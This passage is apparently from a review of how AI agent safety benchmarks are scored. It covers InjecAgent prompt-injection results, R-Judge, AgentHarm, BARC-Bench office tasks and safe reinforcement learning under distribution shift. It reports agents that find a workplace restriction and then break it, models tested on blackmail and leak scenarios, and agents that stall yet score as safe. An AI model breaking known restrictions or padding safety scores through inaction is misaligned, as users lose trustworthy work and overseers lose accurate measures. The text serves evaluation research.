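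In InjecAgent, some models produce output that the scorer cannot interpret. Llama-3.1-8B gave valid output in only 116 of 300 cases, and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 297. Wang and colleagues calculated how often each model resisted the attack under three rules:

| What happens to invalid output | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't count | 31.9% | 71.0% |
| It counts as a successful attack | 12.3% | 70.3% |
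| It counts as safe | 73.7% | 71.3% |

Llama scores as either far less safe than Gemini or slightly safer, depending on whether invalid (unreadable) output counts as safe. Models with more general knowledge tended to produce more valid output (rank correlation 0.55), so counting invalid output as safe generally favours weaker models.

R-Judge has a similar problem with a judge that makes no distinctions. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the records the judge flags really are unsafe) with recall (how many of the unsafe records it flags). A judge that calls everything unsafe has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share $\pi$ of records that are unsafe. Its score is therefore

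$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of records are unsafe, so a judge that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Testing a judge that always gives the same answer is an easy way to check a scoring rule, as is testing the null policy, which never acts.

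### What the audit could not settle

The audit found no single answer to whether these benchmarks measure safety or just capability. Even within R-Judge, the answer depends on the metric. MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model correctly cleared.

Wang and colleagues also compared knowledge with three kinds of behaviour outside the four benchmarks. More knowledgeable models did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), though the second link shrank to −0.16 when the researchers widened the comparison to 40 models. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) had almost no link with knowledge among the original models (0.08) and a modest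 one in the larger group (0.34).

Once the researchers adjusted for knowledge, none of the three main safety scores clearly predicted success at the customer-service tasks. This doesn't prove that safety and skill are unrelated, because with so few models the study could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62. MMLU and GPQA test what a model knows rather than how well it uses tools or carries out a plan, so they may miss the skills whose absence makes an agent look harmless.

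The strongest adjusted link was between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, at 0.72. Both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so some agreement is unsurprising. The link hardly changed (0.67) when a separate measure of refusals replaced AgentHarm's score, which suggests the link comes mostly from refusals rather than bungled attempts. None of the tests estimated harm in real use.

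The audit also shows that small samples can mislead. Among the first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at labeling R-Judge's safe records as safe. The correlation was −0.64, but it was 0.02 when the sample grew to 18 models.

### BARC-Bench and the case for letting an agent defer

Some benchmarks deliberately give credit for inaction. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 110 ordinary office requests in nine simulated workplaces. In one request, a manager wants to meet with an employee about a formal plan to improve her performance. The agent may book the room, but it should not put the reason on a calendar that the whole company can read.

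An attempt is a *safe completion* if the agent does the job without harm, *unsafe* if it takes at least one harmful action, and a *deferral* if it stops and asks the user before doing any harm. Both safe completions and deferrals pass. Each agent tries each task five times, and its main score is the share of tasks with no unsafe attempt. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 72.7%. Claude Fable 5.1 managed 37.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 23.6%, while DeepSeek V4-Pro came last with 9.1%. The benchmark includes only tasks that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had usually failed, so these rates overstate the danger of a typical office request.

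There is a good case for letting deferrals pass. In 19 of the tasks, doing exactly what the user asked would cross a boundary the user has overlooked, and the right response is to adapt the plan or ask. Li and colleagues also argue that one breach at work can do irreversible harm, whereas a question usually takes the user a minute. Deferring also takes some competence, because the agent has to notice a problem and hand the decision to somebody who can make it, which a stalled agent does not do.

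The scoring formula gives more credit for inaction than that argument justifies. It counts only violations, so an agent that crashed at the start of every attempt would pass all 110 tasks. Occasional stalls also raise the score. An agent that does something unsafe in 10% of its attempts, independently each time, has a 59% chance of getting through five attempts without a violation. If it silently stalls at the start of half its attempts, that chance rises to 77%.

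Li and colleagues acknowledge that their main figure measures how well agents avoid harm and that they scored completion more coarsely. But they describe the results in the abstract as tasks "completed safely", even though the results include deferrals. The paper doesn't show how many passes were deferrals or what the agents would have done if they had received an answer.

Its analysis of failures is more informative about competence. GPT-6 Astra failed 30 tasks, and in half of them it had found the relevant restriction and then acted against it. For the other three agents the share was 41–44%. Failing to find the decisive evidence explained no more than about 5% of any agent's failures. Many of these failures are therefore closer to competent violations than to stalls, and a benchmark that tests for violations is well suited to finding them.

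### Two opposite errors

A benchmark can misjudge an agent's safety by treating every stall as safe or every failure as unsafe. In PhoneSafety, the first rule ranks AutoGLM as safer than Gemini. The second makes AutoGLM and MAI-UI 8B look almost equally dangerous, at 81.0% and 82.6%, although MAI-UI took three times as many unsafe actions.

Both rules assign a price to inaction without mentioning it. Let $w$ be the average harm from doing nothing useful, as a fraction of the harm from an unsafe action. An agent with $U$ unsafe actions and $N$ cases of nothing useful then does a total harm of

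$$H=U+wN.$$

The lenient rule sets $w=0$ and the strict one sets $w=1$. AutoGLM has $U=65$ and $N=489$, while Gemini has $U=71$ and $N=189$. AutoGLM therefore does less harm than Gemini only if $65+489w<71+189w$, or $w<0.02$, which means that a stall does less than a fiftieth of the harm of an unsafe action. AutoGLM does less harm than Kimi 2.5, which has $U=168$ and $N=261$, as long as $w$ is below about 0.45.

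The right value of $w$ depends on where people will use the agent. It is 0 for the robot on the still floor and 1 for the robot on the moving belt. PhoneSafety ends after one proposed action, so failing to act has no consequences in the test. But if a user asks an agent to block a stolen bank card and it taps the wrong part of the screen, the thief can keep spending. A score that gives credit for inaction overstates the safety of weak agents whenever $w$ is close to 0 in the test and higher in use.

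Setting $w=1$ everywhere avoids that mistake but doesn't show what a developer has to fix. A stalled agent needs more skill or a fallback policy, whereas an agent that commits competent violations may become more dangerous with more skill. MAI-UI took a relevant action at 46% of the moments and an unsafe one at 28.5% of all moments. If training taught it to take a relevant action every time but left its conditional safety at 37.9%, its unsafe rate would more than double, to 62%.

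## Which fails first when conditions change

Most benchmarks score an agent under one set of conditions. To find out whether safety or competence fails first, experimenters have to measure both reward and cost before and after changing those conditions. Few studies publish both, and the results of those that do are easy to misread.

### From deliberate attacks to ordinary shifts

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) disturbed an agent's observations without changing its environment. They found that the optimal policies for many safe reinforcement learning problems become unsafe under carefully chosen disturbances. They proposed two attacks, one that maximizes the agent's cost and one that maximizes its reward.

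An attack that increases the agent's reward can reliably make the agent unsafe. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest reward $J_r$ among all those that keep cost $J_c$ within the limit $d$. Under attack, the agent in effect follows some other policy $\pi'$. If $J_r(\pi')>J_r(\pi^*)$, then $J_c(\pi')>d$, because no policy within the limit earns more than $\pi^*$. So an agent can look more competent while it breaks its cost limit. This shows that such a failure is possible, but it doesn't show that the failure is common, since somebody has to design the attack.

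The later paper *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies a shift that nobody designs to do harm, the move from a simulator, where robots train, to the real world. Engineers often train these robots across many simulators with different physics, but this controls only the average amount of unsafe behavior. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy scores 0 for unsafe behavior in nine simulators and 0.5 in a tenth. Its average score is 0.05, within a limit of 0.1. If the real robot behaves as it did in the tenth simulator, its score is five times the limit. The paper proves that the real score is at most the average simulated score plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulated and real physics. Its method adds a penalty wherever the simulators' predictions of what happens next differ, and it kept two real robots within their limits without any real-world training.

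Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a policy may become unsafe after a change before its long-run performance drops much. An average over a whole run can hide a short burst of violations, so Tomashevskiy counts them in short windows after each change. This order is a premise of the work, though, and the experiment is a poor test of it. The simulated merging traffic has a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each set of conditions lasts two steps on average. A car that stalls while merging may also get hit, so a violation doesn't imply that the agent kept its skill.

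### Robot arms in unfamiliar scenes

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearest sets of paired numbers. The researchers tested vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one experiment, the model π0.5 had to move objects around a simulated table without touching the obstacles on it. The researchers changed one feature of the scene at a time. The table shows the results as percentages of runs, with the remaining runs in the last column.

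| Change | Success | Collision | Failure without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 2.7 | 39.3 |
| Image noise | 58.0 | 3.3 | 38.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60.3 | 4.7 | 35.0 |
| Camera viewpoint | 60.7 | 4.7 | 34.6 |
| Background scene | 60.0 | 2.0 | 38.0 |
| Layout of objects | 56.3 | 6.3 | 37.4 |
| Unfamiliar object | 56.7 | 3.3 | 40.0 |

Collisions more than doubled with a new layout, while success barely changed. The obstacles in these tasks stay still, so a motionless arm that starts clear of them hits nothing. The extra collisions must therefore have come from a moving arm.

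A violation ends a run immediately and makes it a failure, but some of the runs that ended in a collision might otherwise have finished the task. Depending on whether none or all of them would have, the arm could do the task in 58.0% to 60.7% of runs before the layout changed and 56.3% to 62.6% afterwards. These ranges overlap, so there is no sign that the arm's skill at the task fell.

Each condition had only 150 runs (five tasks, ten trials per task and three training seeds), so the comparison is between roughly 4 collisions and 9. With six changes tested, one difference of that size could easily be chance. The training data also included varied layouts and viewpoints, so these shifts may have been mild.

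### Robots with unfamiliar physics

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) changed the physics instead in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. They used robots from Safety-Gymnasium, where a robot parked on clear floor usually incurs no cost. Minjae Kwon also led the insulin-dosing study.

Researchers trained six existing algorithms on a simple robot, once with fixed physics and once with gravity, friction, mass and other properties that changed every episode. Total reward across training was 25.87 with fixed physics and 16.49 with varying physics, while cost rose from 18.0 to 38.41, even though the researchers gave the algorithms the size of each change. Because the agents learned in two different settings, the comparison shows that varying physics makes the problem harder to learn, but it doesn't show how an already trained agent fails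 when conditions change.

Kwon and colleagues also tested agents after training, multiplying the physical properties by 0.15–0.3 or by 1.7–2.5. Two algorithms, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, kept earning high rewards but had many violations. Both had also had many violations in training, so this is not clear evidence that safety fails first. CPO had few violations and earned little reward, but on several tasks it had never learned much. The researchers' own method, which includes a shield that estimates the current physics from the robot's recent movements, earned high rewards with few violations.

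In three of the four tasks, the test layouts also contained two extra hazards, so cost could have risen even if the agents had behaved exactly as before.

### Three patterns of reward and cost

*Reward falls and cost stays low.* The CoinRun agent that jumps up and down on the spot is an example. Competence may have failed first, but any agent that stalls in a fail-safe environment produces the same numbers. We can't tell from them how the agent would have behaved near a hazard, because it may never have reached one.

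Reward fell and cost rose both when Kwon and colleagues varied the physics during training and when the insulin-dosing agents treated unfamiliar patients. Safety and competence may have failed separately, but a single loss of skill can also cause both changes, as it does on the moving belt. Averages taken before and after the shift cannot show which change came first.

The shift can also make the environment more dangerous. Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s stops issuing commands, and drag brings it to rest after 0.3 m. If the damping falls to 0.15 times its normal value and the mass stays the same, the robot coasts for 2 m. A stall that used to be harmless now carries it into a hazard 1 m ahead, although the agent is no worse than before.

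*Reward holds and cost rises.* The viewpoint and layout tests by Cui and colleagues fit this pattern, though their samples are small. An agent that does its task as often as before has not generally stalled or started to act erratically, so lost competence is a poor explanation for the extra cost. Only this pattern is clear evidence that safety failed before competence, provided that the shift added no new dangers.

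Changing what the agent sees, such as the camera viewpoint, gives the cleanest test because it can't change the cost of the null policy from a given state. That cost depends on the physics and the cost function, so a new layout or a slippery floor can change it.

Even a clean result describes an agent in a particular environment. Suppose a robot arm's position error follows a bell curve centred on zero. The arm can grasp a cup if it is off by no more than 3 cm in either direction, and it passes an obstacle on one side. The table shows how often the arm fails as a change in conditions increases the standard deviation of its error.

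| Standard deviation of the error | Misses the cup | Hits an obstacle 2 cm away | Hits an obstacle 5 cm away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.3% | 2.3% | Almost never |
| 1.5 cm | 4.6% | 9.1% | 0.04% |
| 2.5 cm | 23% | 21% | 2.3% |

If collisions are limited to 5% and the obstacle is 2 cm away, the arm exceeds the limit while still grasping the cup more than 95% of the time. With the obstacle 5 cm away, the arm misses almost a quarter of its grasps before collisions come near the limit. The arm and its errors are the same in both cases, but moving the obstacle 3 cm changes whether safety or grasping fails first.

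### When fewer violations mean less safety

An agent that loses competence may stop reaching the places where it could do harm. Here is an invented example. Before a shift, 80 of 100 runs reach a hazard and 4 of those violate the safety limit. Afterwards, only 20 of 100 runs reach the hazard and 3 violate the limit. Since

$$\frac{\text{violations}}{\text{runs}}=\frac{\text{encounters}}{\text{runs}}\times\frac{\text{violations}}{\text{encounters}},$$

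the two results are

$$0.80\times 0.05=0.04\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.20\times 0.15=0.03.$$

The agent's risk at each encounter with the hazard triples, even though its raw violation rate falls from 4% to 3% and makes it appear slightly safer. If an update restored its ability to reach the hazard without improving its behaviour there, 12% of runs would end in a violation.

*ShieldVLA (2026)* reports that cost fell on one simulated navigation task when the experimenters changed the colours or lighting. Its robots have a safety critic, a network that estimates how dangerous each action is. The paper attributes the drop to the critic becoming more pessimistic about unfamiliar images and switching the robot to recovery behaviour sooner. That caution is useful, but total cost alone doesn't show whether the robot handled hazards better or met fewer of them.

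Dividing by encounters can also mislead, because the runs that reach the hazard are not a random sample. In the invented example, the 20 runs that still reach it may be those in which the agent kept most of its skill, so 15% would understate the risk for the rest. PhoneSafety's conditional safety has the same weakness. An experimenter with a simulator can avoid this by starting the agent beside the hazard, in the same set of states before and after the shift.

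Fewer encounters also make the risk per encounter harder to estimate. If that risk had not changed after the shift, chance would still put at least 3 of the 7 violations among the 20 later encounters about 14% of the time. Getting 200 encounters after the shift would take about 1,000 runs.

Encounters also differ in length. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated arm that successfully lifted a pot but spent 62% of the run too close to at least one hazard. The number of encounters would be the same for an arm that brushed past the same hazards in a second. The paper therefore also reports *risk exposure time*, the number of steps a robot spends inside a warning zone or beyond it.

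### What an experiment should report

An experiment that aims to show which fails first could follow this procedure:

1. **Say what changed.** Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five possible sources of a shift: the starting state, the observations, the way a policy's choices become actions, the physics and the reward. For safety, the experimenter should add the hazards and the cost function. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of learning methods depends on which source changes, so robustness to one shift says little about another.
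2. **Run the null policy at every level of the shift.** It should start both from the usual states and from states that the agent visits. This shows how much of any rise in cost comes from the environment.
3. **Count encounters.** Report how many runs reach a hazard, how long they stay near it, and how many violations occur per encounter.
4. **Label each violation** as a stall, erratic action or a competent violation.
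5. **Increase the shift in steps.** Let $J_r(\delta)$ and $J_c(\delta)$ be the agent's reward and cost at shift size $\delta$, and let $\rho$ be the share of the original reward that still counts as competent, such as 90%. Then compare

$$\delta_{\text{competence}}=\min\{\delta:J_r(\delta)<\rho\,J_r(0)\}\quad\text{and}\quad\delta_{\text{safety}}=\min\{\delta:J_c(\delta)>d\}.$$

If $\delta_{\text{safety}}$ is smaller, safety fails first. The answer can change with $\rho$ and $d$, so the experimenter should fix both in advance. (The formula assumes positive rewards and an agent that starts within its limit.)

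Readers also need to know the best possible result. In an extreme example from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), forbidden areas block the whole path. No agent can reach the goal safely, so a score of zero is no measure of its skill. In Cui and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar objects held in a human hand, a conventional planner with privileged information about the scene succeeded in 87.0% of runs without a single collision, while π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% and collided in 10.0%. Most of those collisions were therefore avoidable.

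Labelling the violations is the hardest step, because an arm that wobbles beside an obstacle and then hits it may have lost control or may have been trying to get around it. The statistical test that Langosco and colleagues used to detect goal-directed behaviour worked on paths in a small grid, but a robot arm has far more ways to move.

A practical alternative is to rerun the violation in a simulator. The experimenter returns the agent to a moment just before the violation, makes the hazard intangible but still visible, and continues the run several times with small variations. If the agent usually completes its task or heads consistently for some other target, the violation was competent. If it does nothing effective, it has stalled. If it keeps moving but ends up somewhere different each time, its action was erratic. Some cases remain hard to classify, such as a skilled agent that slips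 once and recovers. The test also doesn't work for real-world accidents, because they can't be rerun.

None of the experiments described here follows the whole procedure. Lyu and colleagues come closest, because they separate safe from unsafe runs among both successes and failures. They tested simulated robot arms in 66 scenarios with dangers such as hot surfaces, fragile objects and a second arm. The first four columns of results show how often each outcome occurred, and the last two can be calculated from them.

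| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Unsafe share of failures | Share of unsafe runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 29% | 29% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 43% | 28% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 48% | 24% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 54% | 24% |

About a quarter of all unsafe runs are successes. These are mostly competent violations, since the arm broke a limit but finished the job. The unsafe failures could be stalls, erratic action or competent violations that ended badly, and the published results don't separate them. The results also don't include the null policy, which would probably do well from a starting position clear of the hazards. But an arm that stalls too close to a hot surface stays in danger until it moves away.

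### How each side can read the evidence

Cui and colleagues' finding that collisions rose without a clear fall in success supports the expectation that safety fails first, as does the attack that raises reward and cost together. The theoretical argument is that an agent that maximizes reward under a cost limit often ends up exactly at the limit, because a safety margin would reduce its reward. Any shift that raises its cost even slightly then causes a safety failure, while a slight fall in reward hardly counts as lost competence. This is a good reason to build in a margin, like the one As and colleagues create with their penalty. But the argument depends partly on how people define the two failures, since cost has a strict limit and reward usually has none.

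Experiments with visual changes are weaker evidence that safety fails before skill than they first seem. Lyu and colleagues report that as images got worse, cost rose before safe success had fully collapsed. But safe success may already have been falling by then, and either violations or lost skill can lower it.

The case for competence failing first is that failed runs rarely end in harm. In every condition that Cui and colleagues tested on the table, failures without a collision outnumbered collisions by at least about six to one. They describe arms that halted, wobbled until time ran out, got stuck in awkward positions or carefully picked up the wrong object. The extra caution in *ShieldVLA* also fits this view. However, halting was safe on the table because the obstacles were stationary. In the benchmark's harder tasks, moving obstacles and human hands may hit an arm that halts in their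 path. Most of the harmless failures also occurred without any shift, so they are weak evidence of what a shift does.

A third possibility is that safety and competence fail together because they depend on the same skills. Lyu and colleagues take this view. In their table, models that succeeded less often had a larger share of unsafe failures, which supports their view and is the opposite of what we would expect if incompetence made these arms harmless. But they compared four models with different designs rather than tracking one model as it lost skill. When they made the layouts harder, safe success fell and cost rose in all five models tested, but the harder layouts also had more hazards and less room to move.

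A better comparison uses the same model and varies only how much training it gets. Cui and colleagues trained π0.5 on either 50 or 500 demonstrations per task, then tested it with the unfamiliar hand-held objects. The extra training raised success from 48.9% to 51.3% and reduced collisions from 12.7% to 10.0%. But a collision automatically counts as a failed run, so the 2.7-point fall in collisions could account for the whole 2.4-point rise in success.
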